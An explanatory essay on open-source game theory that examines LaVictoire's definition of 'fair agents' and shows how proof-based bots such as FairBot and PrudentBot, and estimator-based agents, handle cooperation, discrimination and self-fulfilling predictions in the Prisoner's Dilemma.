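# Agents defined by subjective probability estimators, and the properties such estimators need

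## What does it mean to define an agent through a probability estimator?

In game theory and decision theory, an agent is a party that makes choices. Game theory studies situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others do, and decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it is unsure of the result. An agent usually acts on subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how likely it considers an event, given the information it has. Often these events are the choices of other agents. The part of the agent that produces the probabilities is an estimator, a procedure that takes a statement about the outcome of a game or a computation and returns a probability for it.

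Definitions of agents often mention probabilities without describing the estimator that produces them. In many settings this omission does little harm. A farmer who acts on a forecast of rain, for example, does not change whether it rains. The omission matters more when agents can read one another's code, because the event that one agent estimates may itself depend on an estimate. The researcher Patrick LaVictoire, posting as orthonormal, encountered this problem when he tried to define a "fair agent" in *orthonormal's shortform*, a thread of brief posts on the discussion site LessWrong. He defined a fair agent as one that acts only on its subjective probabilities about how certain games turn out. He admitted in a footnote that he had not worked out what properties those probabilities must have.

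### The game

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a story in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. In the abstract game, keeping silent becomes "cooperate" and confessing becomes "defect". The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet once and neither can reward or punish the other later. A LessWrong post, *Predictable Defect-Cooperate*, uses payoffs that make the arithmetic easy. The first number in each cell of the table below goes to the player on the left.

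| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose a player assigns a probability of 0.7 to the other player cooperating, regardless of its own choice. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5, and defecting has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. For a general estimate p, the expected utilities are 5p and 2 + 8p. Defecting is better by 2 + 3p, which is positive for every p, so the estimate doesn't affect the choice.

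A best response to the other players' strategies is a strategy with the highest expected utility against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. With the payoffs above, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 2.

A mixed strategy gives a probability to each available action. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action with probability one third. This is safe but sometimes misses chances to win. LaVictoire's 2012 LessWrong post *Decision Theories* points out that one should play Paper against a player who always throws Rock. To do this, an agent needs a way to predict the other player's action, which an estimator provides.

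The same post describes a tournament in which people submit programs to play for them. Each program receives the source code of its opponent and of the game, has its own source of randomness and keeps no memory between rounds. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who works on such games, described the same arrangement to Daniel Filan in *49*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. He explained that submitting a program changes little if the program just outputs an action. Access to source code is crucial because it lets a program cooperate with some programs and defect against others. The calculation with 0.7 assumed that the player's choice did not affect that figure, but this assumption can fail against a program that reads its opponent's code.

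### Matching code and proving behaviour

The first solutions compared the text of the two programs. Several authors, including J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s, described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 5. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 2, because CliqueBot defects. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

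Two copies of CliqueBot will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. A harmless rewording has the same effect. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one programmer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they differ, defect, else cooperate". The two programs express the same idea, but they defect against each other because their source code differs. One could add a list of approved source codes, but then a person has to do all the reasoning about which programs to trust in advance.

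FairBot tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with it, rather than comparing text, and cooperates exactly when it finds a proof. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs output. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call this property being unexploitable.

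When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". The argument, whose original form the paper credits to Vladimir Slepnev, goes as follows.

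1. By the way FairBot works, □A implies B and □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) implies "A and B", and Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever the system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. So it proves "A and B".

Each program finds its proof and both cooperate. A version that searches only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough. The four steps don't depend on how either program is written, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate with each other, unlike CliqueBots.

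FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 5 when defecting would have earned it 10. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition. FairBot meets it, but proving this requires proving that no proof of DefectBot's cooperation exists, which implies that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

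The paper proves that, within the class of programs it studies, any program that checks only how the opponent treats the program itself, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, also cooperates with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so its checks give the same results for both and it cannot tell them apart. To provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a program in this class must also check how the opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does. A useful definition of agents that respond to behaviour must therefore allow checks on how an opponent would treat other agents.

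### An estimator and a rule

A search for proofs ends with a proof or without one. Many questions about other programs have no proof within reach, and one may still want a graded answer. Replacing proof with probability gives an agent in two parts. The estimator P assigns probabilities to some statements s₁, …, sₖ, and a rule f turns these numbers into a mixed strategy:

strategy = f(P(s₁), …, P(sₖ)).

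FairBot fits the pattern crudely. Its P returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise, and its f cooperates when P returns 1. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* discusses a better fit, NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it predicts for its opponent. If the margin is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.7, it cooperates with probability 0.75. The post notes that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, and the payoffs above show why. Against a NicerBot that predicts accurately, a player can cooperate with probability 0.95 and still meet full cooperation. The player's expected utility is then 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25, slightly more than the 5 it would get by always cooperating.

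UncertainBot, a program from *Predictable Defect-Cooperate*, maximizes expected utility, and its choice depends on its probability estimate. It faces PrudentBot with probability q and CooperateBot with probability 1 − q. If it cooperates, it gets 5 in both cases. If it defects, it gets 2 against PrudentBot, which also defects, and 10 against CooperateBot, which still cooperates. The expected utility of defecting is therefore 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q, which is more than 5 when q is below 5/8. For example, UncertainBot defects at q = 0.5, where defecting is worth 6, and cooperates at q = 0.75, where defecting is worth 4. If the possible opponents are instead PrudentBot and DefectBot, cooperating is worth 5q and defecting always gets 2, so the threshold above which UncertainBot cooperates falls to 2/5.

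The example assumes that PrudentBot's action will match UncertainBot's. The post's author admits not knowing how to reconcile this with Löb's theorem, so the thresholds are best read as an illustration of how an agent uses an estimate to choose. They also show why the statements given to P can concern a third program. UncertainBot needs the probability that its opponent is PrudentBot rather than CooperateBot, and those two differ in how they treat DefectBot. "The opponent defects against DefectBot" is a statement about the outcome of a game, and in the first mixture its probability is exactly q.

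LaVictoire had already divided programs in much this way in the 2012 tournament. Every decision theory in *Decision Theories* contains an "inference module" that deduces facts about the opponent from its code, and he held that the theories differ in how well they use this module, not in how good the module is. On that view, f is the part of interest. But his well-written module either gives a correct answer or returns "Unknown", which already constrains its behavior a good deal. An estimator instead returns a number for every statement it is given, and f treats a badly wrong 0.99 the same as a well-founded one.

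### Why call a problem fair?

People who compare decision theories soon encounter problems rigged against one of them. Filan gives an example in which somebody works out which decision theory a person follows, punches followers of one particular theory and pays everyone else a million dollars. The followers do badly, but it would be odd to count this against their theory.

Barasz and colleagues make the same point precisely. For any program X, there is a program Y that cooperates with everyone except X. Against Y, X gets at most 2, while DefectBot gets 10. Since such a Y exists for every X, no program is best in the sense of doing at least as well as all others against every opponent.

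The natural remedy is to set aside problems that reward or punish an agent for how it is built. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, calls a class of problems fair when the payoffs depend only on the agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithms. A problem that pays ten dollars for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. A problem that pays the ten dollars only to an agent that chose X because it comes before Y alphabetically, and nothing to an agent that chose X for the money, is unfair because the payoff depends on the agent's reasoning as well as its choice.

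Barasz and colleagues apply a similar idea to the players. They call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic proves that both act the same way against every opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot are "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions toward them and toward simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike. CliqueBot does not, since it defects against a logically equivalent variant of itself with different text.

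However, behaviour is hard to define when programs can recognize text. Filan pointed out that the two rewordings of CliqueBot quoted earlier behave differently, because each looks for its own text and so cooperates with a program that the other defects against. They are equivalent only if compared by how they behave toward "impartial" programs, and he noticed that defining "impartial" this way would be recursive. Oesterheld agreed that a decision situation should depend on behaviour, but thought that even this was probably not enough.

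LaVictoire addressed a further complication that arises in games between programs. Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend only on the players' actions, not on how the players chose them. But the opponent is also part of the problem, and it can treat agents differently based on how they choose. In his earlier comment in the thread, LaVictoire wrote that he had found no formal definition of a fair problem in the literature he knew, and he listed four verdicts that should follow from such a definition.

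Two examples concern Newcomb's problem. A very good predictor, Omega, puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box and leave a second box, which holds a smaller sum. LaVictoire counts this problem as fair, even when the prediction has 1% random noise. He counts it as unfair if Omega instead bases its decision on whether the player consciously endorses taking one box, since a player might endorse one thing and do another.

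The Prisoner's Dilemma is fair if the players act on each other's predicted actions in this game and in other fair games, as PrudentBot does when it checks how an opponent treats DefectBot. It is unfair if they act on predicted actions in unfair games. In LaVictoire's example, BlueEyedBot attempts proof-based cooperation only with opponents that have blue eyes, and MetaBlueEyedBot attempts it only with opponents that predictably cooperate with BlueEyedBot. MetaBlueEyedBot therefore discriminates by eye color indirectly, even though it never checks an opponent's eyes.

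Another user in the thread objected to the whole project, arguing that an agent has to work out for itself which situations it may be in and should be ready for observations in general, so classifying some thought experiments as fair does not help it. That may be right as advice on how to build an agent, but it does not settle which failures count against the agent once it is built. The construction of Y shows that judging this requires some line between fair and unfair thought experiments.

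### LaVictoire's definitions

His second comment offers what he calls "current candidate definitions". There are four of them, and each depends on the ones before.

A *fair environment* is a probabilistic function F(x₁, …, xₙ) = [X₁, …, Xₙ] from the actions of n players to their payoffs. "Probabilistic" means that the same actions can lead to different payoffs by chance. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma is a fair environment in which F(cooperate, defect) = [0, 10]. The function's only inputs are the actions, so a player's code, motives or appearance can affect the payoffs only through what the player does.

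An *agent* is a random variable A(F, A₁, …, Aₙ) that takes a fair environment F and the list of all the agents in it, including itself, and returns a mixed strategy over its available actions. This definition is very permissive, because an agent receives full descriptions of the others and may use them in any way. CliqueBot is an agent, and so is BlueEyedBot if a program's eye colour can be determined from its description.

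The restriction comes with the *fair agent*. In words, such an agent settles on its mixed strategy solely by how likely it thinks certain actions are. The actions are those of finitely many agents playing in fair environments, and any agent brought in from outside the original problem has to be a fair agent too. In symbols, A has an estimator P, and its strategy may depend only on a finite collection of estimates

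P( Fⱼ(A₁, …, Aₙ, B₁, …, Bₘ) = [X₁, …, Xₙ₊ₘ] ), for j = 1, …, k.

Here F₁, …, Fₖ are fair environments that the agent chooses, and B₁, …, Bₘ are additional fair agents that it may introduce to pose the question. Not every agent has to appear in every environment. This is the earlier split into P and f, except that the statements that go into P must now be about the outcomes of games.

For example, suppose A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent Z, and B₁ is DefectBot. DefectBot is trivially fair because its strategy is constant and doesn't depend on any estimates. A queries its estimator twice.

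- How does the game between A and Z come out? Say P gives 0.80 to [5, 5] and 0.12 to [10, 0], with A's payoff first. Z cooperates in both outcomes, so A puts Z's cooperation at 0.92.
- How would the game between Z and DefectBot come out? Say P gives 0.95 to [2, 2], the outcome in which Z defects.

Let f be the rule "cooperate if both figures are above 0.9, otherwise defect". A then cooperates, behaving like a version of PrudentBot that requires high probability instead of proof. Even this example depends on the estimator's properties. Adding 0.80 to 0.12 makes sense only if P's numbers combine as probabilities should, and the first question also covers A's own action, which A has not chosen yet.

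LaVictoire's text refers to probabilities of actions, but his formula uses probabilities of payoffs. The difference does not matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each of the four pairs of actions has its own pair of payoffs. In a game where two of the opponent's actions give everyone the same payoffs, however, an agent using the formula could not estimate the probability of each action separately.

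A *fair problem* is a fair environment with one designated player, where all the other agents are fair agents. The designated player is the one being evaluated, and it can be anything, including an agent that isn't fair.

We can now say which versions of Newcomb's problem are fair. We can treat Omega as a second player who either fills the box or leaves it empty. *Decision Theories* suggests the same approach, with a payoff to the predictor for matching the player's decision. An Omega that acts on its estimate of the probability that the player takes one box is a fair agent, and a mixed strategy accounts for the 1% noise. An Omega that acts on what the player endorses is not fair, because endorsement is neither an action nor a payoff in any fair environment. PrudentBot's kind of question is admissible, as the example showed, but MetaBlueEyedBot's is not, because it introduces BlueEyedBot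 as an additional agent. Additional agents must be fair, and BlueEyedBot is not.

This definition is clearly adapted from that of modal agents. A modal agent's action is a logical formula applied to what is provable about the opponent's actions toward it and toward a fixed set of simpler modal agents. LaVictoire, one of the paper's six authors, replaced the formula with the rule f, the simpler modal agents with the agents B₁, …, Bₘ, and provability with P. He also extended the definition from one two-player game to any fair environment with any number of players. This makes it much more general, but it has drawbacks, which the footnotes to the second comment cover.

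### What the footnotes leave open

One minor technical difficulty is that an agent has to return a strategy for every possible fair environment, and there are infinitely many. A definition that picks some action in each without a rule for picking may need the axiom of choice, the set theory principle that allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. LaVictoire thinks he might have to give every environment a default action.

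Another question is whether the definitions determine what each agent does. If A's strategy depends on an estimate of Z's action, and Z's on an estimate of A's, we want a fixed point, which is a set of estimates that equal the probabilities produced when every agent acts on them. For modal agents, Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas have a unique solution. For fair agents, LaVictoire only says that he thinks there should be a unique fixed point, which is why he allowed chance in the environments and strategies. He adds that he might be wrong, or might need to restrict the environments further.

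The clause about additional agents uses "fair" to define "fair", which LaVictoire calls an infinite recursion. Modal agents avoid this by having ranks. An agent of rank 2 may refer only to agents of ranks 0 and 1, so the chain of references always ends. LaVictoire considers a similar system in which an agent's rank is the largest number of environments it can reason about in making any decision, and each Bᵢ must rank below A. He thinks this would work but worries that it would exclude some interesting, well-defined agents. He is also unsure whether requiring the additional agents to be fair is enough to exclude every agent like MetaBlueEyedBot.

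LaVictoire's remaining footnote, on the words "subjective probabilities", begins "Grossly underspecified." This problem didn't arise with modal agents because they use provability in Peano Arithmetic in place of an estimator. Provability is the same for every agent, and the proof that modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike relies on how provability handles equivalent statements. A fair agent has its own estimator P, and the definition allows P to give different probabilities for two opponents that act alike in every game. Limiting A's queries then achieves very little because, as LaVictoire observes, one can cheat by writing BlueEyedBot into the estimator.

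## Can any rule of conduct be hidden inside the estimator?

LaVictoire mentions the cheat in one sentence, but it is easy to carry out. BlueEyedBot attempts proof-based cooperation only with blue-eyed opponents and defects against the rest. It is not a fair agent because its strategy depends on eye colour. Its programmer can get around this by splitting the program into an estimator and a rule.

- The estimator P takes the statement "Z cooperates with A" and looks up Z's eye colour in Z's program. If the eyes are brown, P returns 0. If they are blue, P searches for a proof that Z cooperates, and returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't.
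- The rule f cooperates if P's answer is at least 1/2 and defects otherwise.

This program makes the same choices as BlueEyedBot in every Prisoner's Dilemma. But its strategy now depends only on a subjective probability about the outcome of a fair environment, which is all the definition of a fair agent requires. The other definitions then fail too. A fair problem may contain any fair agents as opponents, so a Prisoner's Dilemma against the rewritten BlueEyedBot counts as fair. MetaBlueEyedBot also becomes admissible, because the agent it refers to now meets the definition of a fair agent.

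### Hiding an arbitrary rule

LaVictoire's remark covers only BlueEyedBot, but we can extend it to every rule of conduct. Let g be any rule that takes an opponent's program Z and returns a mixed strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a probability of cooperating. Even a strange rule is allowed, such as "cooperate with probability 0.3 if the length of Z is a prime number, and otherwise defect".

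Now build an agent that asks its estimator one question about the game with Z. Let P answer with the number g(Z), and let f cooperate with whatever probability P returns. Then

strategy = f(P(s)) = P(s) = g(Z).

In a game with more than two actions, the agent asks about a fair environment with one outcome for each of its actions, and f copies the whole list of probabilities. So for every agent, there is one that behaves identically and counts as fair. The definition therefore allows any rule of conduct, as long as the rule is written into P. To exclude any behavior, the definition needs some requirement on P.

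### Coherence

The mildest requirement is coherence, which means that P's probabilities satisfy the axioms of probability. The usual argument for it uses bets. Suppose P assigns 0.7 to "Z cooperates" and 0.6 to "Z defects", and an agent treats these numbers as fair prices. It will pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if Z cooperates, and 0.60 for one that pays 1 if Z defects. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends 1.30 to get 1 back. If P is coherent, no set of bets at its prices can guarantee such a loss.

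The rewritten BlueEyedBot passes this test. For a brown-eyed Z, it gives 0 to cooperation and 1 to defection, which add up to 1. In the general construction, the two numbers are g(Z) and 1 − g(Z). Coherence only constrains the probabilities of statements that are logically related, such as "Z cooperates" and "Z defects". Statements about a blue-eyed program and a brown-eyed program aren't logically related, so P can give 1 to the first program's cooperation and 0 to the second's.

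We could read coherence more strictly and require P to give probability 1 to everything that has a proof. A P that gives 0 to the cooperation of a brown-eyed CooperateBot would then fail, since that program's cooperation has a very short proof. But this already requires P to be right about particular programs. Research on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, examines how closely an algorithm can approach this requirement.

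### Accuracy and self-fulfilling estimates

An estimator is accurate if its estimates match the true probabilities. Requiring accuracy rules out the general construction as it stands, because g(Z) usually has nothing to do with how likely Z is to cooperate. It also rules out the rewritten BlueEyedBot, whose estimator is wrong about the brown-eyed CooperateBot.

However, a small change makes the construction work. LaVictoire's formula lets A query P about the outcomes of A's own games, and these outcomes include A's action. A can therefore query the probability of "A cooperates with Z". P returns g(Z), f copies it, and A cooperates with probability g(Z), so the estimate is exactly right for any g. With the payoffs used earlier, A can get this number by adding P's estimates for [5, 5] and [0, 10], the two outcomes in which A cooperates. P can also be accurate about Z's action, since f ignores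 that part of the answer.

This estimate is self-fulfilling, meaning it is correct only because agents act on it. We could forbid agents to ask about their own actions, but estimates of an opponent's action can be self-fulfilling too.

Suppose programs are marked blue or brown by a comment in their code, which has no effect when they run. Agent A is marked blue and cooperates if it estimates that the probability of its opponent cooperating is at least 1/2. Its estimator assigns probability 1 to every program marked blue and 0 to every program marked brown. Agent B is marked brown and uses the same threshold, but its estimator is accurate.

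- **A plays B.** A sees the brown mark, estimates 0 and defects. B correctly predicts this, estimates 0 and defects as well. A's estimate was right, and each player gets 2.
- **A plays a copy of itself.** Each sees a blue mark, estimates 1 and cooperates. Both estimates were right, and each player gets 5.

A check of A's record in these games would find no errors. But if A had given B an estimate of 1, A would have cooperated, B would have predicted that and cooperated too, and the estimate would again have been right. A's and B's estimates have two fixed points here, and the mark determines which one the players reach. A's prejudice lowers its own payoff, since it gets 2 from the game with B when it could have had 5.

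A's estimator does make mistakes against other opponents. It expects a blue DefectBot to cooperate and a brown CooperateBot to defect. The author can correct these mistakes and still keep the discrimination, as the table shows.

| Opponent's rule | A estimates 1 and cooperates | A estimates 0 and defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Estimate is right | Estimate is wrong |
| Always defect | Estimate is wrong | Estimate is right |
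| Do what it correctly predicts A will do | Estimate is right | Estimate is right |

The author can have the estimator give the only right answer in the first two rows and consult the mark only in the third. The corrected estimator is accurate against all three kinds of opponent. (An opponent that does the opposite of what it predicts would make both estimates wrong, which is a separate difficulty.) So accuracy protects opponents whose action doesn't depend on A, but not the conditional cooperators in the third row, which are the opponents that made program games interesting.

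Programmers have used marks like these. Filan entered a tournament of short JavaScript programs in which many entries cooperated with any program containing a string that announced cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from around 2014, whose entries searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words but defected anyway. An accurate estimator would not have assigned a high probability to that program cooperating, so the program belongs in the second row of the table. But if all the programs containing the words had cooperated with one another and defected against the rest, the words would have been a perfect predictor.

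### Equal estimates for programs that behave alike

The mark is a comment that does nothing, so it is natural to require P to give equal estimates for programs that behave alike. Let B′ be a copy of B with a blue mark instead of a brown one. The two programs carry out the same instructions, so it seems A would have to treat them the same way.

That depends on what "behave alike" means. Barasz and colleagues count programs as equivalent only if they act the same way against every opponent, and B and B′ do not. A defects against B and cooperates with B′. Each of them predicts this correctly, so B defects against A while B′ cooperates. They behave differently only because A's estimates for them differ, yet that is enough to satisfy the requirement. Under this strict definition, the requirement adds nothing beyond accuracy. Programs that act the same way against every opponent also act the same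 way against A, so an accurate estimator already gives them equal estimates.

To exclude the mark, we have to leave opponents that respond to marks out of the comparison. Two programs would then be equivalent if they act alike toward every opponent that responds only to what programs do, not to their text. B and B′ pass this test, so A must give them the same estimate. Filan's similar definition in terms of "impartial" programs was recursive, but he thought one simple program might be enough to start from. CooperateBot is an obvious candidate, since it treats every opponent the same.

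Even with a good definition, no algorithm can decide behavioural equivalence in general. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which states that no algorithm can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs. "Does this program behave like CooperateBot?" is a question about behaviour, and its answer differs between programs. The theorem also limits estimators. It rules out any algorithm P that always returns a number, gives equal estimates for programs that behave alike, and puts the probability of cooperation at 1/2 or more for CooperateBot and below 1/2 for DefectBot.

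1. Let N be a program that runs forever and never chooses an action. P must return some number for N. Suppose it is below 1/2.
2. Take any computation M, and write a program Z that ignores its opponent, runs M, and cooperates once M has stopped.
3. If M stops, Z behaves like CooperateBot, so P returns at least 1/2. If M never stops, Z behaves like N, so P returns less than 1/2.
4. P's answer therefore reveals whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every M, so P cannot exist.

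If P returns 1/2 or more for N, the same argument works with a Z that defects once M has stopped. So an estimator that always returns a value and treats equivalent programs alike can't put CooperateBot and DefectBot on different sides of the threshold. Every program in the argument ignores its opponent, so the result holds under both definitions of equivalence.

One solution is to give up the guarantee of an answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents and respond to what they do. Such programs treat opponents that act the same in the same way, without having to decide whether they are equivalent. But if two programs simply ran each other, neither would finish. Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise running its opponent and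 copying the result. If ε is 0.1, a chain of simulations between two copies lasts ten levels on average. The copy at the bottom cooperates and each copy above it does the same, so both players cooperate. But a simulation against N never ends.

Another option is to replace equivalence with something a computer can check. Cooper and colleagues had to do this to test whether a program's action depended on its private random numbers. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this, so they check whether the program reads those numbers at all. Their check also catches harmless programs that read the numbers and ignore them. For an estimator, a similar approach might be to delete comments and spacing from the code before giving it to P. A cheating author could then put the mark somewhere else, such as in a pointless calculation that blue programs perform before they act.

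Equal estimates also allow discrimination based on irrelevant behaviour. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Cooperating with DefectBot is foolish, but an estimator could use it as a mark in place of the blue comment. LaVictoire's list of verdicts seems to permit this, because cooperating with DefectBot is an action in a fair game. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot, but for a better reason.

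### One public estimator

A could discriminate because its author wrote its estimator. If everyone had to use the same public estimator, individual authors could no longer adjust their own to favour particular programs. But whoever wrote the public estimator could still make it favour some programs, and this would affect everyone who used it.

Suppose the public estimator P estimates that two blue programs will cooperate with each other, and that both players will defect in any game involving a brown program. Agents with a threshold of 1/2 will make these estimates true. A brown agent gains nothing by ignoring P, because its opponent will defect regardless, and it would earn 0 by cooperating instead of 2 by defecting.

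The author of P can also arrange worse bargains. Oesterheld gave Filan an example of an equilibrium between programs that compare source code, in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player accepts this because the second would always defect if the first submitted any other program. With our payoffs, the player who cooperates 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, and the other gets 0.6 × 5 = 3.

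A public P could assign these roles by colour. It would estimate that blue programs cooperate with brown ones 60% of the time and that brown programs always cooperate with blue ones. If either program is not built to act as P predicts, P would forecast mutual defection instead. Brown programs would do better to comply, because they would get 3 by complying and 2 from mutual defection. P's estimates about the programs that comply would be coherent and accurate, and everyone would share them. Game theorists use the term "correlated equilibrium" for signals that no player gains by disregarding.

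### Why proofs are harder to rig

Provability alone determines FairBot's estimates, so its programmer has no numbers to set. The programmer could try to rig the proof system by adding an axiom that brown programs never cooperate. But Peano Arithmetic proves that a brown CooperateBot cooperates, so the new system would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, so the rigged FairBot would cooperate with everyone.

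One could instead add a narrower axiom, that one particular brown FairBot defects against the rigged one. The corresponding estimate was self-fulfilling in the game between A and B, but the axiom is not, because adding an axiom never removes a proof. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if both systems include a common system in which the argument from Löb's theorem works. Here that common system is Peano Arithmetic, so the rigged FairBot finds a proof that the brown one cooperates, and it cooperates too, despite the axiom.

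A programmer can still write "if the opponent is brown, defect" in front of the proof search. The program then treats blue and brown CooperateBots differently, although they are behaviourally equivalent, so by the theorem of Barasz and colleagues it isn't a modal agent. The definition of modal agents therefore excludes BlueEyedBot with no further requirement on an estimator.

Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the argument from Löb's theorem, which shows that two FairBots cooperate, doesn't depend on cooperation being good. If we swap the labels, we get programs that defect when they can prove that the opponent defects and otherwise cooperate, and two of these defect against each other. Filan compared this to choosing which self-fulfilling prophecy to set up. So proof-based agents make self-fulfilling predictions too, but their programmers choose the prediction by choosing which statement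 the agent tries to prove, and FairBot tries to prove the same statement about every opponent.

Oesterheld also said that it is hard to explain intuitively why Löb's theorem works. James Payor found a condition for cooperation that avoids this difficulty. A player *betrays* its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player in Payor's sense cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will not betray it. There is a short proof that two such players cooperate.

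1. Suppose there is a proof that the opponent of a fair player cooperates. Betrayal requires defection, so there is also a proof that the opponent doesn't betray the fair player. The fair player therefore cooperates.
2. It follows that a fair player never defects when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. In other words, a fair player never betrays anyone.
3. Step 2 is itself provable. When two fair players meet, each can prove that the other will not betray it, so both cooperate.

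*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) gives a version for groups. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □ stand for provability as before. Payor's lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then x is provable. The proof is elementary. Since x implies □x → x, a proof of x would give a proof of □x → x, and x would then follow by the assumption. So □x → x is provable, and applying the assumption again yields x.

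The LessWrong post *is there only one fairbot* explains that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's, though they look different, and that a third condition due to Slepnev is equivalent to both. Showing this requires some of the deeper theory of provability. The post asks whether every program that cooperates with itself, can't be exploited and doesn't refer to third programs is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter who worked on the question with the language model Claude replied that this is true if the program's condition never places one claim of provability inside another.

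With nested claims, the commenter found other programs, such as one that cooperates if it is provable that the opponent's cooperation is provable. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PrudentBot can't prove that the program defects against DefectBot. The classification appears only in a forum comment, but the counterexample is easy to check. So someone designing a proof-based agent has some choices, but far fewer than someone designing an estimator, who can pick any number between 0 and 1 for each opponent separately.

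### What proofs cost

Proof-based agents can deal with fewer opponents. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network. FairBot would find no proof and defect, even if the network would cooperate. Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but raised the same concern with Filan. Filan replied that he sees the proofs as a model of players with good beliefs about each other, but he did not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

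Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that limit their proof search, and Oesterheld and Filan agreed that the two players don't need to use the same limit. But some opponents defeat a proof-based agent even when it can search forever. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, which resemble FairBot, but each relies on more layers of assumptions that arithmetic is consistent than the one before. They state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with programs far enough along in the family, although they only sketch the proof.

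FairBot treats the absence of a proof as a reason to defect, and if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would find a proof of anything and cooperate with everyone. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes an agent meant to avoid this. The agent searches at the same time for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect, and acts on the first one it finds. It cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, but runs forever if neither proof exists. transhumanist_atom_understander found the conditions for cooperating and defecting by brute-force search and admits to having no rationale for them.

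Finally, a modal agent can't randomize. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* studies modal agents in games like this one, where a player can randomize only over which agent to submit. It finds that such games don't always have a Nash equilibrium that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Barasz and colleagues had already listed replacing provability with probabilistic reasoning as an open problem. They expected this to allow mixed strategies and bring in all the complexities of bargaining, along with some new ones. LaVictoire's fair agents make this replacement.

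## What properties can a computable estimator have?

A probability usually expresses uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin will land. An agent that reads its opponent's code faces logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can reduce. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we haven't seen, and thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. Our uncertainty is logical if instead the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation.

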